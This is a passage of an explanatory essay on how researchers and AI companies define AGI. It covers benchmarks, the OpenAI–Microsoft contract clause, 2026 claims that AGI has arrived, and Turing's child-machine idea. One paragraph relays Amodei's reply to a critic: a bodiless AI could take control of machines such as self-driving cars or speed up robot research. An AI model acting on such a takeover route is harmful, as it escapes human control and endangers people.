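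A strict minimum also gives odd results for the senses. A deaf adult might score close to zero on auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. A more reasonable rule might set a modest minimum for the abilities that most tasks depend on, such as learning and memory, and a higher bar for the average.

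An average score can also hide how hard the questions were. Prunty and colleagues compare it to a high jumper's 85% success rate, which means little unless you know the height of the bar. They prefer to estimate the difficulty at which a system starts to fail.

Reliability raises a similar problem. A model that gets 98% of easy questions right, with random mistakes, will get four in a row right only about 92% of the time. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which checks whether models answer simple questions correctly every time rather than just once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). It has 544 prompts, in groups of four variations on the same question. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The exam is separate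 from the ten-faculty protocol.

### Experts or ordinary people?

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. The machine has no time limit.

A one-second AGI would have to beat experts at things like recognizing objects in pictures and knowing what happens if you push a string. A one-hour AGI would have to sit exams, diagnose patients and learn the rules of new games. A one-month AGI could found a startup or write an operating system, and a one-year AGI would beat humans at basically everything. In 2023 Ngo thought existing systems were one-second AGIs and close to one-minute AGIs.

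Ngo chose experts because most people have hardly any experience of most tasks, so it isn't clear what beating "most humans" at chess or coding would mean. He doubted that the exact level of expertise would matter much. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only people who have the skill.

One reader objected that an answer an expert gives in one second can depend on decades of work. The physicist Ed Witten could instantly answer many questions about string theory using intuitions built up over his career, and no AI of the time could have answered them. Ngo replied that months of original research should count as a task lasting months, and that quizzing a machine on one expert's private specialty is unfair. This seems reasonable for obscure questions, but it leaves the time limit somewhat unclear, since almost everything an adult does quickly depends on years of earlier learning.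 Another reader pointed out that becoming a surgeon takes much longer than a year, so a one-year AGI might still be unable to learn a new profession.

Some people reject expert standards because they think a definition of general intelligence should include most humans. If AGI has to do anything that any human can do, it has to match Einstein at physics, and almost everyone who has ever lived would fail that test. People who hear that AGI is far away may then conclude that machines are still well below ordinary human ability, when they are only below the level of a genius.

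The usual reply is that people feared or hoped for AGI because of what it might do. Most scientific discoveries and major inventions come from people with unusual abilities, so a machine with only typical abilities might not have those effects. A compromise would be to compare the machine with a typical person who has had some training in the task, perhaps a month. For chess, this would set the standard above someone who has never seen a chessboard but below a grandmaster.

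The typical person seems the better comparison for deciding whether a machine's intelligence is general, because generality means being able to solve a wide range of problems, and ordinary people already can. Experts are a better comparison for predicting whether a machine could run a research laboratory. A single threshold can't serve both purposes well, which is a good reason to report several levels, as Morris and colleagues do.

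None of these frameworks uses children as its reference group, and none requires a body. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and moving parts. They do, however, test how quickly a system can move a mouse pointer. Burnell and colleagues include motor control in their list of abilities but don't cover touch in detail. Ngo's definition covers only cognitive tasks.

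A typical five-year-old would do badly by any of these adult standards. On the Hendrycks test, she would lose most of the 20 points that cover mathematics, reading and writing, and many of the points for general knowledge. But she would probably get some points for long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 got none, because she could retell a story she heard the day before.

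## How do AI companies define AGI, and what has depended on the definition?

AI companies usually define AGI in a sentence, if they define it at all, while researchers' frameworks can run to dozens of pages. For almost seven years, one of these one-sentence definitions helped determine how long Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology, which Microsoft had built into products such as its Copilot assistants.

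### OpenAI and paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." This excludes chatbots that need someone to check every step and systems that only match human performance. It also leaves out abilities that nobody pays for, such as getting a joke or remembering a friend's birthday, unless they are part of a job.

Economically valuable work includes the work of roofers and nurses, although the charter doesn't mention a body. Whether a machine has to be able to do their jobs to qualify as AGI depends on the word "most". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organization RAND point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that this word is ambiguous. Suppose an economy has ten workers, four with office jobs that pay $100,000 a year and six with manual jobs that pay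 $50,000. The office jobs are 40% of all jobs but bring in 57% of all pay. A machine that could do only the office jobs would qualify if "most" refers to pay, but not if it refers to the number of jobs.

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes an "Economic Turing Test" proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. An AI agent passes the test if it does a job and gets hired without revealing that it is a machine. Once AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by pay, Mann would say that "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, has arrived.

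OpenAI has used other definitions besides the charter's. When Microsoft first invested, in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one human, like a combination of Curie, Turing and Bach. This is a much higher standard than the charter's, since most paid work doesn't require world-class expertise. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* doesn't mention work in its definition, which is "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". More recently, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), repeated in *Our principles* that the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but didn't define AGI.

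In July 2024 Bloomberg reproduced an OpenAI document that set out five levels of progress. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them:

1. chatbots
2. "reasoners" that solve problems as well as humans do
3. agents that can take actions
4. innovators that help with invention
5. systems that can do the work of a whole organization

OpenAI's levels mostly describe different ways of using AI, whereas Google DeepMind's compare a system's performance with that of skilled adults. OpenAI's levels also don't indicate where AGI begins, and Fortune (2024) speculated that the company had avoided the term because it had become so loaded. OpenAI presumably expected systems to reach the levels in order, but a model with uneven abilities might help with new mathematics before it could reliably book a trip.

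### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, avoids the term AGI. In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he calls it imprecise and too loaded with hype and science fiction. He prefers "powerful AI" and repeats his full definition of it in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so it could prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. It could use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and work on a task for days or weeks without supervision, asking questions when it needed to. There would be enough computing power to run millions of copies, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

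The number of copies depends on how many chips a company owns, not on what the model can do. Suppose a company trained a model that outperformed every living scientist but had only enough chips to run a hundred copies. The model would have the abilities Amodei describes, but a hundred copies would not amount to a country of geniuses. He includes the copies to identify the point at which AI could change or endanger civilization. Their number matters a lot for that purpose, but much less for deciding whether a machine's intelligence is general.

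In Amodei's definition, powerful AI has no body but can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In response to the objection that an AI without a body couldn't take over the world, he argues that it could take control of machines such as self-driving cars or speed up research on robots, and that people already get a great deal done through others they have never met. On this view, a sufficiently capable AI could acquire a body if it needed one.

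Google DeepMind's definition, which Fletcher and Khan quote, is "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". The AI only has to match people, and the tasks don't have to be ones anyone would pay for. Noticing that a colleague is upset and learning a card game both count, though few people earn a living from either. The ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues are an attempt to specify the cognitive tasks. The definition doesn't require physical skill. "Most" is even harder to apply here than in OpenAI's definition, because governments keep lists of occupations and wages but nobody has a complete list of cognitive tasks.

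### Meta, xAI and BIGAI

Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2024 that Meta was trying to build general intelligence. He told The Verge that he didn't have a one-sentence definition, and that the important part was breadth. Since 2025 he has talked more about "personal superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that helps individuals with their own goals.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, has used AGI to mean an AI smarter than the smartest human, which is closer to what others call superintelligence. Musser observes that people now seem to treat generality and superhuman ability as one idea.

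The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is a research institute rather than a company. Its founder, Song-Chun Zhu, wants a machine that can handle an unlimited range of physical and social tasks, give itself new ones, and act on values instead of only following instructions. A child who sees someone drop an armful of blocks and helps pick them up without being asked does all of this on a small scale. BIGAI's definition requires a real or simulated body, and its tests draw on how children develop.

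### A machine that can't tidy a room

A hypothetical AI system does most office work. It keeps accounts, answers customers, writes software and manages projects for weeks at a time, somewhat better than most professionals but not as well as the best. But if someone connected it to a good robot and asked it to tidy a child's bedroom, it would leave the socks under the bed and throw out a half-finished jigsaw puzzle.

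| Definition | Would this system be AGI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Perhaps | It depends on whether office work is most economically valuable work |
| OpenAI's 2019 description | No | It isn't a world expert in many fields |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | No | It isn't smarter than Nobel Prize winners |
| Google DeepMind's | Probably | Office work draws on a wide range of cognitive abilities, and the system only has to match people |
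| Musk's | No | It isn't smarter than the smartest human |
| BIGAI's | No | It can't handle ordinary physical tasks |

Meta has no definition to apply. The system fails four of the other definitions, three of them for reasons unrelated to the bedroom. If it improved until it outdid every scientist alive, and its owner had the chips to run millions of copies, it would meet OpenAI's 2019 description and Amodei's and Musk's definitions, even if it still threw out the jigsaw. If it only learned to tidy rooms, it would still fail those three. It would come closer to meeting BIGAI's definition and, because people earn money by cleaning, the charter's.

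### The OpenAI and Microsoft contract

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which planned to cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The full contract stayed private until it became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 36-page contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter.

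Under OpenAI's published rules, quoted by Fortune, its board would decide when the company had attained AGI. Microsoft's license and other commercial terms covered only pre-AGI technology, so if the board had declared AGI, Microsoft could have been left with old models while OpenAI kept the new one. The clause fit OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to using AGI for everyone's benefit and preventing it from concentrating power. According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause at the time because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

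The clause became riskier for Microsoft as it built products on OpenAI's models. In *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) report that the deal also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI itself and capped the size of the models it could train. If OpenAI's board had declared AGI, Microsoft would have had little of its own to use instead.

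The best-known criterion, a profit threshold of about $100 billion, is known only from press reports. The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on it the year before. According to a summary quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI told investors in documents that it would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this as an addition to the charter's definition, so a system would have had to outperform people and also be able to generate those profits. OpenAI was operating at a loss and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

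The threshold is fairly sensible as a contract term, because it would have stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI and leaving the agreement before it had the means to pay its early investors in full. But it can produce both false positives and false negatives when used to define intelligence. Apple makes about $100 billion in profit a year, mostly by selling phones, which are not generally intelligent. A machine that could do everything a person can might earn very little if several competitors sold equally good ones.

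OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft on October 28. A panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI's board could no longer decide alone. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, so a declaration could no longer end its access. Microsoft could also pursue AGI by itself or with other partners.

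A good deal of money still depended on the panel. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. AGI would also end the exclusivity of Microsoft's license, and Microsoft would no longer have the right to be the only cloud company offering OpenAI's models for use in other firms' software. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* objected that the companies hadn't revealed who would be on the panel, what criteria it would use or even what AGI meant. If the panel had only the charter's sentence to guide it, it would have had to decide whether "most" work meant most jobs or most pay.

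On February 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement with Microsoft that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. Both lasted until April 27, when OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's license still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider.

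The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, concluded the same. They are very likely right, because the payments now have a fixed end date and there is no exclusivity left for AGI to end. The announcement doesn't explain what happened to Microsoft's rights to the research methods, so a small part of the agreement may still depend on AGI.

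### Do companies choose definitions that suit them?

Fletcher and Khan call company definitions "political instruments". They argue that a company's wording draws attention to certain abilities, makes its business model look legitimate, and influences what proof investors or regulators can demand. The Decoder complains that AGI has gone from a scientific milestone to a bargaining chip.

In August 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder. About two months later, OpenAI signed a contract that made large payments depend on it. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have said that they want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and will define what that means when the time comes. By then, they could choose a definition that fits whatever they have built.

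The charter's wording is harder to explain by commercial motive. OpenAI adopted it in 2018, when it was a nonprofit with almost nothing to sell, and Microsoft didn't invest until the following year. The motive is clearer in what came later, especially the profit threshold. Even then, the companies' interests differed, since Microsoft gained if AGI came late and OpenAI stood to gain from declaring it early. But OpenAI also needed Microsoft's money and data centers, so it had reason to avoid a dispute. Fletcher and Khan suspect that the threshold rewarded both companies for delay and for staying vague about what the models could do.

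OpenAI's critics have their own interests. Musk, who owned a competing company, claimed in a 2024 court filing that GPT-4 and two of its successors were already a form of AGI, which would have put them outside Microsoft's license. In an interview that year, he used a standard for AGI that GPT-4 came nowhere near meeting, which was being smarter than the smartest human. OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived, but the April revision of its Microsoft contract had already removed most or all of the contractual reward for saying so. The contract therefore doesn't explain the suggestion, though a wish for publicity might.

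An economic definition also has advantages that don't depend on anyone's motives. Sarma and colleagues use one close to the charter's in their forecasting work, and say it emphasizes measurable performance. Economic performance is easier to check than intelligence, because businesses usually discover errors in their accounts fairly quickly, while psychologists still disagree about what intelligence is. An economic definition also addresses whether AGI will take people's jobs, which is what many people most want to know about it.

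Some effects of AGI are easier to observe than others. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, perhaps only inside one company, when it is widely used, and when it measurably changes the economy or society. OpenAI's charter concerns the capability, so a machine could qualify before anyone used it for work. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has proposed a test based on economic change, which METR gives as 10% annual growth in the world economy.

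Nobody would overlook growth that fast, but it might come long after the machine is built. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains appeared across American manufacturing only two to four decades after it began adopting electricity. AI can spread faster because people can use it over the internet, though laws or public distrust could still slow it. Growth figures therefore reflect how quickly AI is adopted as well as what it can do.

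Prices cause another problem, because a task stops being worth much once a machine does it for almost nothing. Suppose a machine takes over all four office jobs in the ten-worker economy at almost no cost, and nothing else changes. It now does work that used to earn 57% of all pay. But the only pay left is the manual workers' $300,000, so at current prices the machine does almost none of the economically valuable work. To avoid this, anyone applying the charter's definition would have to choose one year and use its wages throughout.

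An economic definition also counts a four-year-old's abilities only indirectly. Four-year-olds don't do paid work, but cleaners, nurses and builders use many of the same abilities all day. If the office system could never learn to tidy a bedroom, the wages people still earned for physical work would eventually reflect that.

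## Has AGI already been built?

In 2026 several prominent people began saying that AGI had already been built. Some of them run companies that benefit from the idea, but the most careful argument came in a February comment in *Nature* by four academics at the University of California San Diego: Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. Between them they work on philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science.

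### The San Diego argument

Erika Johnson summarized the argument for the university, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, quotes much of it. It goes roughly like this:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can.
2. Individual humans have general intelligence, although all of them make mistakes and none can do every cognitive task.
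3. People recognize general intelligence in each other from conversation and problem solving, without looking inside anyone's head. They should judge machines the same way.
4. On that sort of evidence, the best language models do at least as well as many humans whose intelligence nobody doubts.

Chen and colleagues conclude that these models have general intelligence too. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, which is roughly what the Turing test checks. Another San Diego team found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the real humans to be human. The middle tier is expert performance, such as gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues said in February that models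 had reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would be unfair because hardly any human reaches it.

They also answer several objections. They respond to the complaint that language models make things up by saying that people have false memories too, and often assert them confidently. One commenter on Daily Nous thought this missed a difference, since a philosophy professor can usually tell you which of her answers might be wrong.

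Another objection is that children learn from a few examples while language models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. That is true of chess skill, but on Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent. So the reply only works for people who already define intelligence by what a system can do.

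Language models rarely act until someone asks them to. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent and still speak only when consulted. They also argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, since people would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's intelligence didn't suffer when he could barely move. Will Conner, another commenter, objected that Hawking had a body and used it to pursue his own goals. Hawking was also able-bodied until his early twenties, so he had learned about physical objects in the usual way.

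Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues dismiss the requirement for a body as a bias towards humans, but their own definition uses humans as the standard. Some of the cognitive tasks humans do involve controlling a body, so the radio alien might be extremely intelligent without having AGI as they define it. Chen and colleagues could answer that "almost all" allows for a few exceptions, but there are many physical tasks.

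The philosopher Tim Maudlin disputes the third premise with an imaginary table that lists a sensible reply to every possible typed conversation. A machine that just looked up its replies in this table would converse perfectly but have no intelligence. Maudlin admits that the table might be larger than the visible universe, but he only needs it to show that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. So how a machine produces its answers is relevant evidence. Similarly, a shopper can recognize fruit at a glance, but should look more closely if she knows that some of the fruit on the shelves is a convincing fake.

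Maudlin's point holds even for someone who cares only about what a machine can do. When a person does well on a difficult exam, we can reasonably assume that she can also remember yesterday's conversation and plan a trip. Given what Hou and colleagues found about language models, the same result is weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities, so judging people and machines by the same evidence is less fair than it sounds. This leaves a gap between the first premise, which covers almost all cognitive tasks, and the fourth, which relies mostly on conversations and exams. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus similarly objects that benchmarks measure specific abilities under controlled conditions.

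The philosophical blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the argument shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters if general intelligence comes in degrees, because a language model could then have a good deal of it, far more than any earlier program, and still not match the range of problems that people can solve.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At a press briefing before the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might look back in a few years and decide that AGI had arrived around then, perhaps with this model.

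When Brockman was asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger (a reference to the old agreement with Microsoft), according to a report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". That is hard to read as a formal declaration, although he closed the briefing by welcoming everyone to the AGI era. He was more direct in an interview quoted by the AGI Society, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

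A few days later Jensen Huang wrote on social media that AGI had arrived with Astra. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that this was his second such announcement of the year. GPUs are the chips that AI companies buy from Nvidia. Neither man said which definition he was using or what would have fallen short of it.

Brockman said that Astra's ability to operate a computer was particularly important because it could fill out forms and work through spreadsheets very quickly. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Astra is much faster, but an assistant with its score still gets a lot wrong. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it remained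 to be seen whether Astra could do advanced work in the real world without critical errors.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Siegler also thinks AGI has become a marketing term, and complained that his computer still couldn't arrange to get his mother home from the airport.

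Information Age asked two Australian researchers about Astra. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said he would be amazed if it matched every human cognitive ability. He was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney doubted that anyone could settle the matter, because she thought no definition or measurement was stable enough to judge Astra by. She added that a high benchmark score shows only that a system is good at that benchmark. Walsh's prediction is easier to check because someone only has to find such tasks.

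### Which tests has Astra taken?

A week after the launch, the AGI Society checked Astra against tests that researchers had proposed for general intelligence over the years. It found good direct evidence for some abilities. This came from the computer tasks, the games of ARC-AGI-3 (which Astra nearly completed in the more generous harness), and FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems on which OpenAI reports a score of 97.6%. Astra did worse on tests of longer practical work, scoring 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (where a model works by typing commands into a computer), and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

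The Society cites only results from earlier GPT models for two of the older tests, the Turing test and the Lovelace test. To pass the Lovelace test, a machine has to produce something its own designers can't explain. That seemed a high standard when Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues proposed it in 2001, because programmers could usually explain what their programs did. It now seems too easy. Bergen, one of the San Diego four, says of language models that "we do not understand why we were successful".

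Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed. Several of the tests in the comparison are also impractical for a model like Astra. To try the coffee test, someone would have to connect it to a robot and find a volunteer willing to let it use their kitchen. In the robot student test, which Ben Goertzel proposed, a machine enrolls at a university, takes the same classes as human students and earns a degree. Models already do well on university exams, but that is only indirect evidence that they could pass this test, because a student also has to work with classmates, handle laboratory equipment and remember material from one semester to the next.

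The most detailed recent proposal is a list of ten tasks that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage drew up in December 2024 for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, and Brundage used to work on policy at OpenAI. They agreed that an AI doing at least eight of the tasks would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

Many ordinary people could do four of the machine's tasks: following a new film and knowing when to laugh, answering questions about a new novel, writing a short biography without making anything up, and learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours. Three others need professional training: writing a persuasive legal brief with no invented cases, producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and translating ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The last three are writing a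 Pulitzer-worthy book, writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and making a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery.

A machine therefore can't reach eight without doing at least one of the prize-level tasks. Most people would get about four, so the list is an odd test of general intelligence. It does test for a combination of breadth and excellence that no human has.

AI can probably do the proof-checking task already. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of its agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. Results on ARC-AGI-3 are encouraging for the video game task, although its games are much simpler than commercial ones. Nobody seems to have scored a single system on all ten tasks.

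### Paid work

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer at Stanford, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, machines would have to do the jobs that humans ordinarily do, and the share of those jobs they could do acceptably would measure progress. The standard in OpenAI's charter is similar, but machines must outperform people, and only at "most" work. Nilsson's test covers jobs of every kind, including manual work.

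The best direct evidence on paid work comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, such as building a small game, animating a video or drawing up architectural plans. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11 hours. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds only if a reasonable client would find its version at least as good.

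The best agent at the launch succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. In the same table, Astra, the model that Brockman associated with the arrival of AGI, scored about 21%.

An increase from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months is very fast, but 41.3% is still less than half. The index is also more lenient than the charter in that the agent only has to equal the professional rather than outperform them, and the index leaves out manual work, teamwork and jobs that require talking to the client. In the earlier example of an economy with ten workers, where office jobs earn 57% of all pay, a machine without a body would have to outperform people at 87.5% of the office work to cover half of all work, measured by pay.

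The economic definition is not met, though the projects may not be typical of office work. Many of them involve design, video or three-dimensional models, and today's AI might do better at bookkeeping or answering customers' emails. Including such tasks could well raise the figure, but it would have to rise a great deal to meet the definition, and Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench doesn't suggest that routine office work is easy for it.

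Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* came to the same conclusion before Astra's release. Todd listed tasks that AI still did worse than almost all humans, including managing a contractor who is redecorating a bathroom, piloting a drone, running a vending machine while someone tries to scam it, and learning from more than about a week of experience. He also thought AI couldn't handle anything that took more than a couple of days. The Fermat project has since made that last claim outdated, at least for work where a computer can check every step, but a contractor's work is harder to check.

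### Mathematics

AI has done far better in mathematics than in freelance work. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that a stronger internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases. Astra then put the proof into a form that a computer could check. In November, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

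In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus asked how many problems Astra had failed to solve. If OpenAI tried fifty conjectures it had picked as promising and solved ten, he wrote, the result would still be amazing, but less so. He also suspected that the advertised computing cost of $2,000 left out the failed attempts and the salaries of the people involved.

OpenAI's next large release suggests a success rate of about 9%, though for a different model. On October 6 the company posted solutions or progress on 372 problems, and Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the model had tried about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt. Making progress on even ten open problems from a list like that would take a human mathematician many years.

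These achievements probably belong in the top tier of the San Diego argument, described there as one that hardly any human reaches. They strengthen the case that AI can perform at a superhuman level, but add little to the case that it is general. It would also be a mistake to credit Astra with what another model did, as the AGI Society points out about Navier–Stokes. If one system solves a problem, a second checks the proof and a third fills in forms, there might be no single system that can do all three.

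### Are the critics moving the goalposts?

People who think AGI has arrived often complain that critics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives the example of chess, which became less important in discussions of intelligence once Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The Turing test has lost importance in much the same way. Chen and colleagues add that critics now expect machines to be perfectly reliable or make revolutionary discoveries, which nobody requires of an individual person.

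Sometimes there's a good reason to change the test. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of about 960 lines that beat the average human score on some IQ tests but couldn't do anything else. People concluded that an IQ test measures something different in a program than in a person, not that the program was as intelligent as the average human.

The complaint is also weaker against standards that people wrote down in advance and haven't changed. OpenAI published its charter in 2018, and Nilsson's test is older. Marcus and Brundage agreed on their ten tasks almost two years before Astra. A critic who says that Astra fails the charter's definition isn't changing the standard.

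People can also lower the standard for AGI. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consulting firm Forrester, says that the first of four stages of AGI has begun. At this stage, an AI works on related tasks over several days, but within a specific domain and under close supervision. Until recently, most people would have called a system limited to one domain "narrow AI."

### The verdict for each definition

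Whether AGI exists depends on the definition, as the table shows for publicly known systems in December 2026. "Untested" means that nobody has published the evidence needed to decide. OpenAI and Anthropic also have stronger unreleased models, which outsiders know too little about to judge.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A wide range of tasks at any level of skill | Met | Language models have done this for years |
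| "Emerging AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Met | They gave ChatGPT this rating in 2023 |
| Almost all human cognitive tasks, judged as people judge each other (Chen and colleagues) | Disputed | Models meet the first two tiers of evidence, but these cover only part of the definition |
| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Untested | Nobody has agreed on the list of tasks, though the freelance results suggest that models fall short |
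| As capable as humans at most cognitive tasks (Google DeepMind) | Untested | Nobody seems to have published a full profile of the ten faculties |
| 100% on ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not met by GPT-5, untested since | GPT-5 scored 57% |
| Any human skill, learned as efficiently as a human learns it (ARC Prize) | Untested | Models have done it only in simple games |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not met | The best result on freelance projects is 41.3%, and manual work is extra |
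| The jobs humans ordinarily do (Nilsson) | Not met | The same evidence applies |
| A university degree (robot student test) | Untested | Exam results cover only part of it |
| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Untested | Nobody seems to have scored one system on all ten |
| "Powerful AI" (Amodei) | Not met | Models excel at mathematics but can't yet do everything a remote worker can |
| Smarter than the smartest human (Musk) | Not met | This is true of some fields, but not across the board |
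| Unlimited physical and social tasks (BIGAI) | Not met | No public system can handle an open-ended range of physical tasks |

Legg and Hutter's formula isn't in the table because it gives every agent a score without saying how high the score has to be.

AI clearly meets only the definitions that require breadth without much skill. Several others remain untested because the tests are expensive. A full ten-faculty profile requires a large sample of adults, and a robot student would need several years at a university willing to enroll it.

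## Why measure a machine against a young child with a body?

The idea of modeling a machine on a child is older than the term "artificial intelligence", but it began as a way to build an intelligent machine, not to test one. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wanted a computer to pass for a human in a typed conversation, and guessed that this would take about a billion binary digits of storage. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that sixty people might finish in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He wanted a faster method, and proposed modeling the machine on a child.

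Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, because then the program could be short. An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, but expected it to go faster because an experimenter can work out why a machine is doing badly. He had already taught one such machine a few things using rewards and punishments, but considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also suggested starting with something abstract, such as chess, and thought people should try both approaches.

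Turing proposed a child machine only as a stage on the way to an adult one, and his test still required adult conversation. Modern language models learn, as he wanted, but their developers train them on adults' writing from the start.

AGI researchers again compared machines with children in October 2009, when a group met in Knoxville, Tennessee, to plan a route to human-level AI. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) describe the results in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, where they discuss the chess computer Deep Blue and IBM's Watson. Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but missed a question about Chicago's airports that any frequent flier could have answered. Using its technology for insurance would have required a lot of reprogramming, which they compare to operating on a person's brain whenever she meets a new kind of task. They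 concluded that such systems lacked the "common sense of a typical five-year-old child".

This remark was a judgment rather than a finding, since nobody had given Watson a test for five-year-olds. The remark was also about systems built for one job. A language model can switch from airports to insurance without being rebuilt, so we would need new evidence to show that the remark still applies.

### Foundations, schooling and age norms

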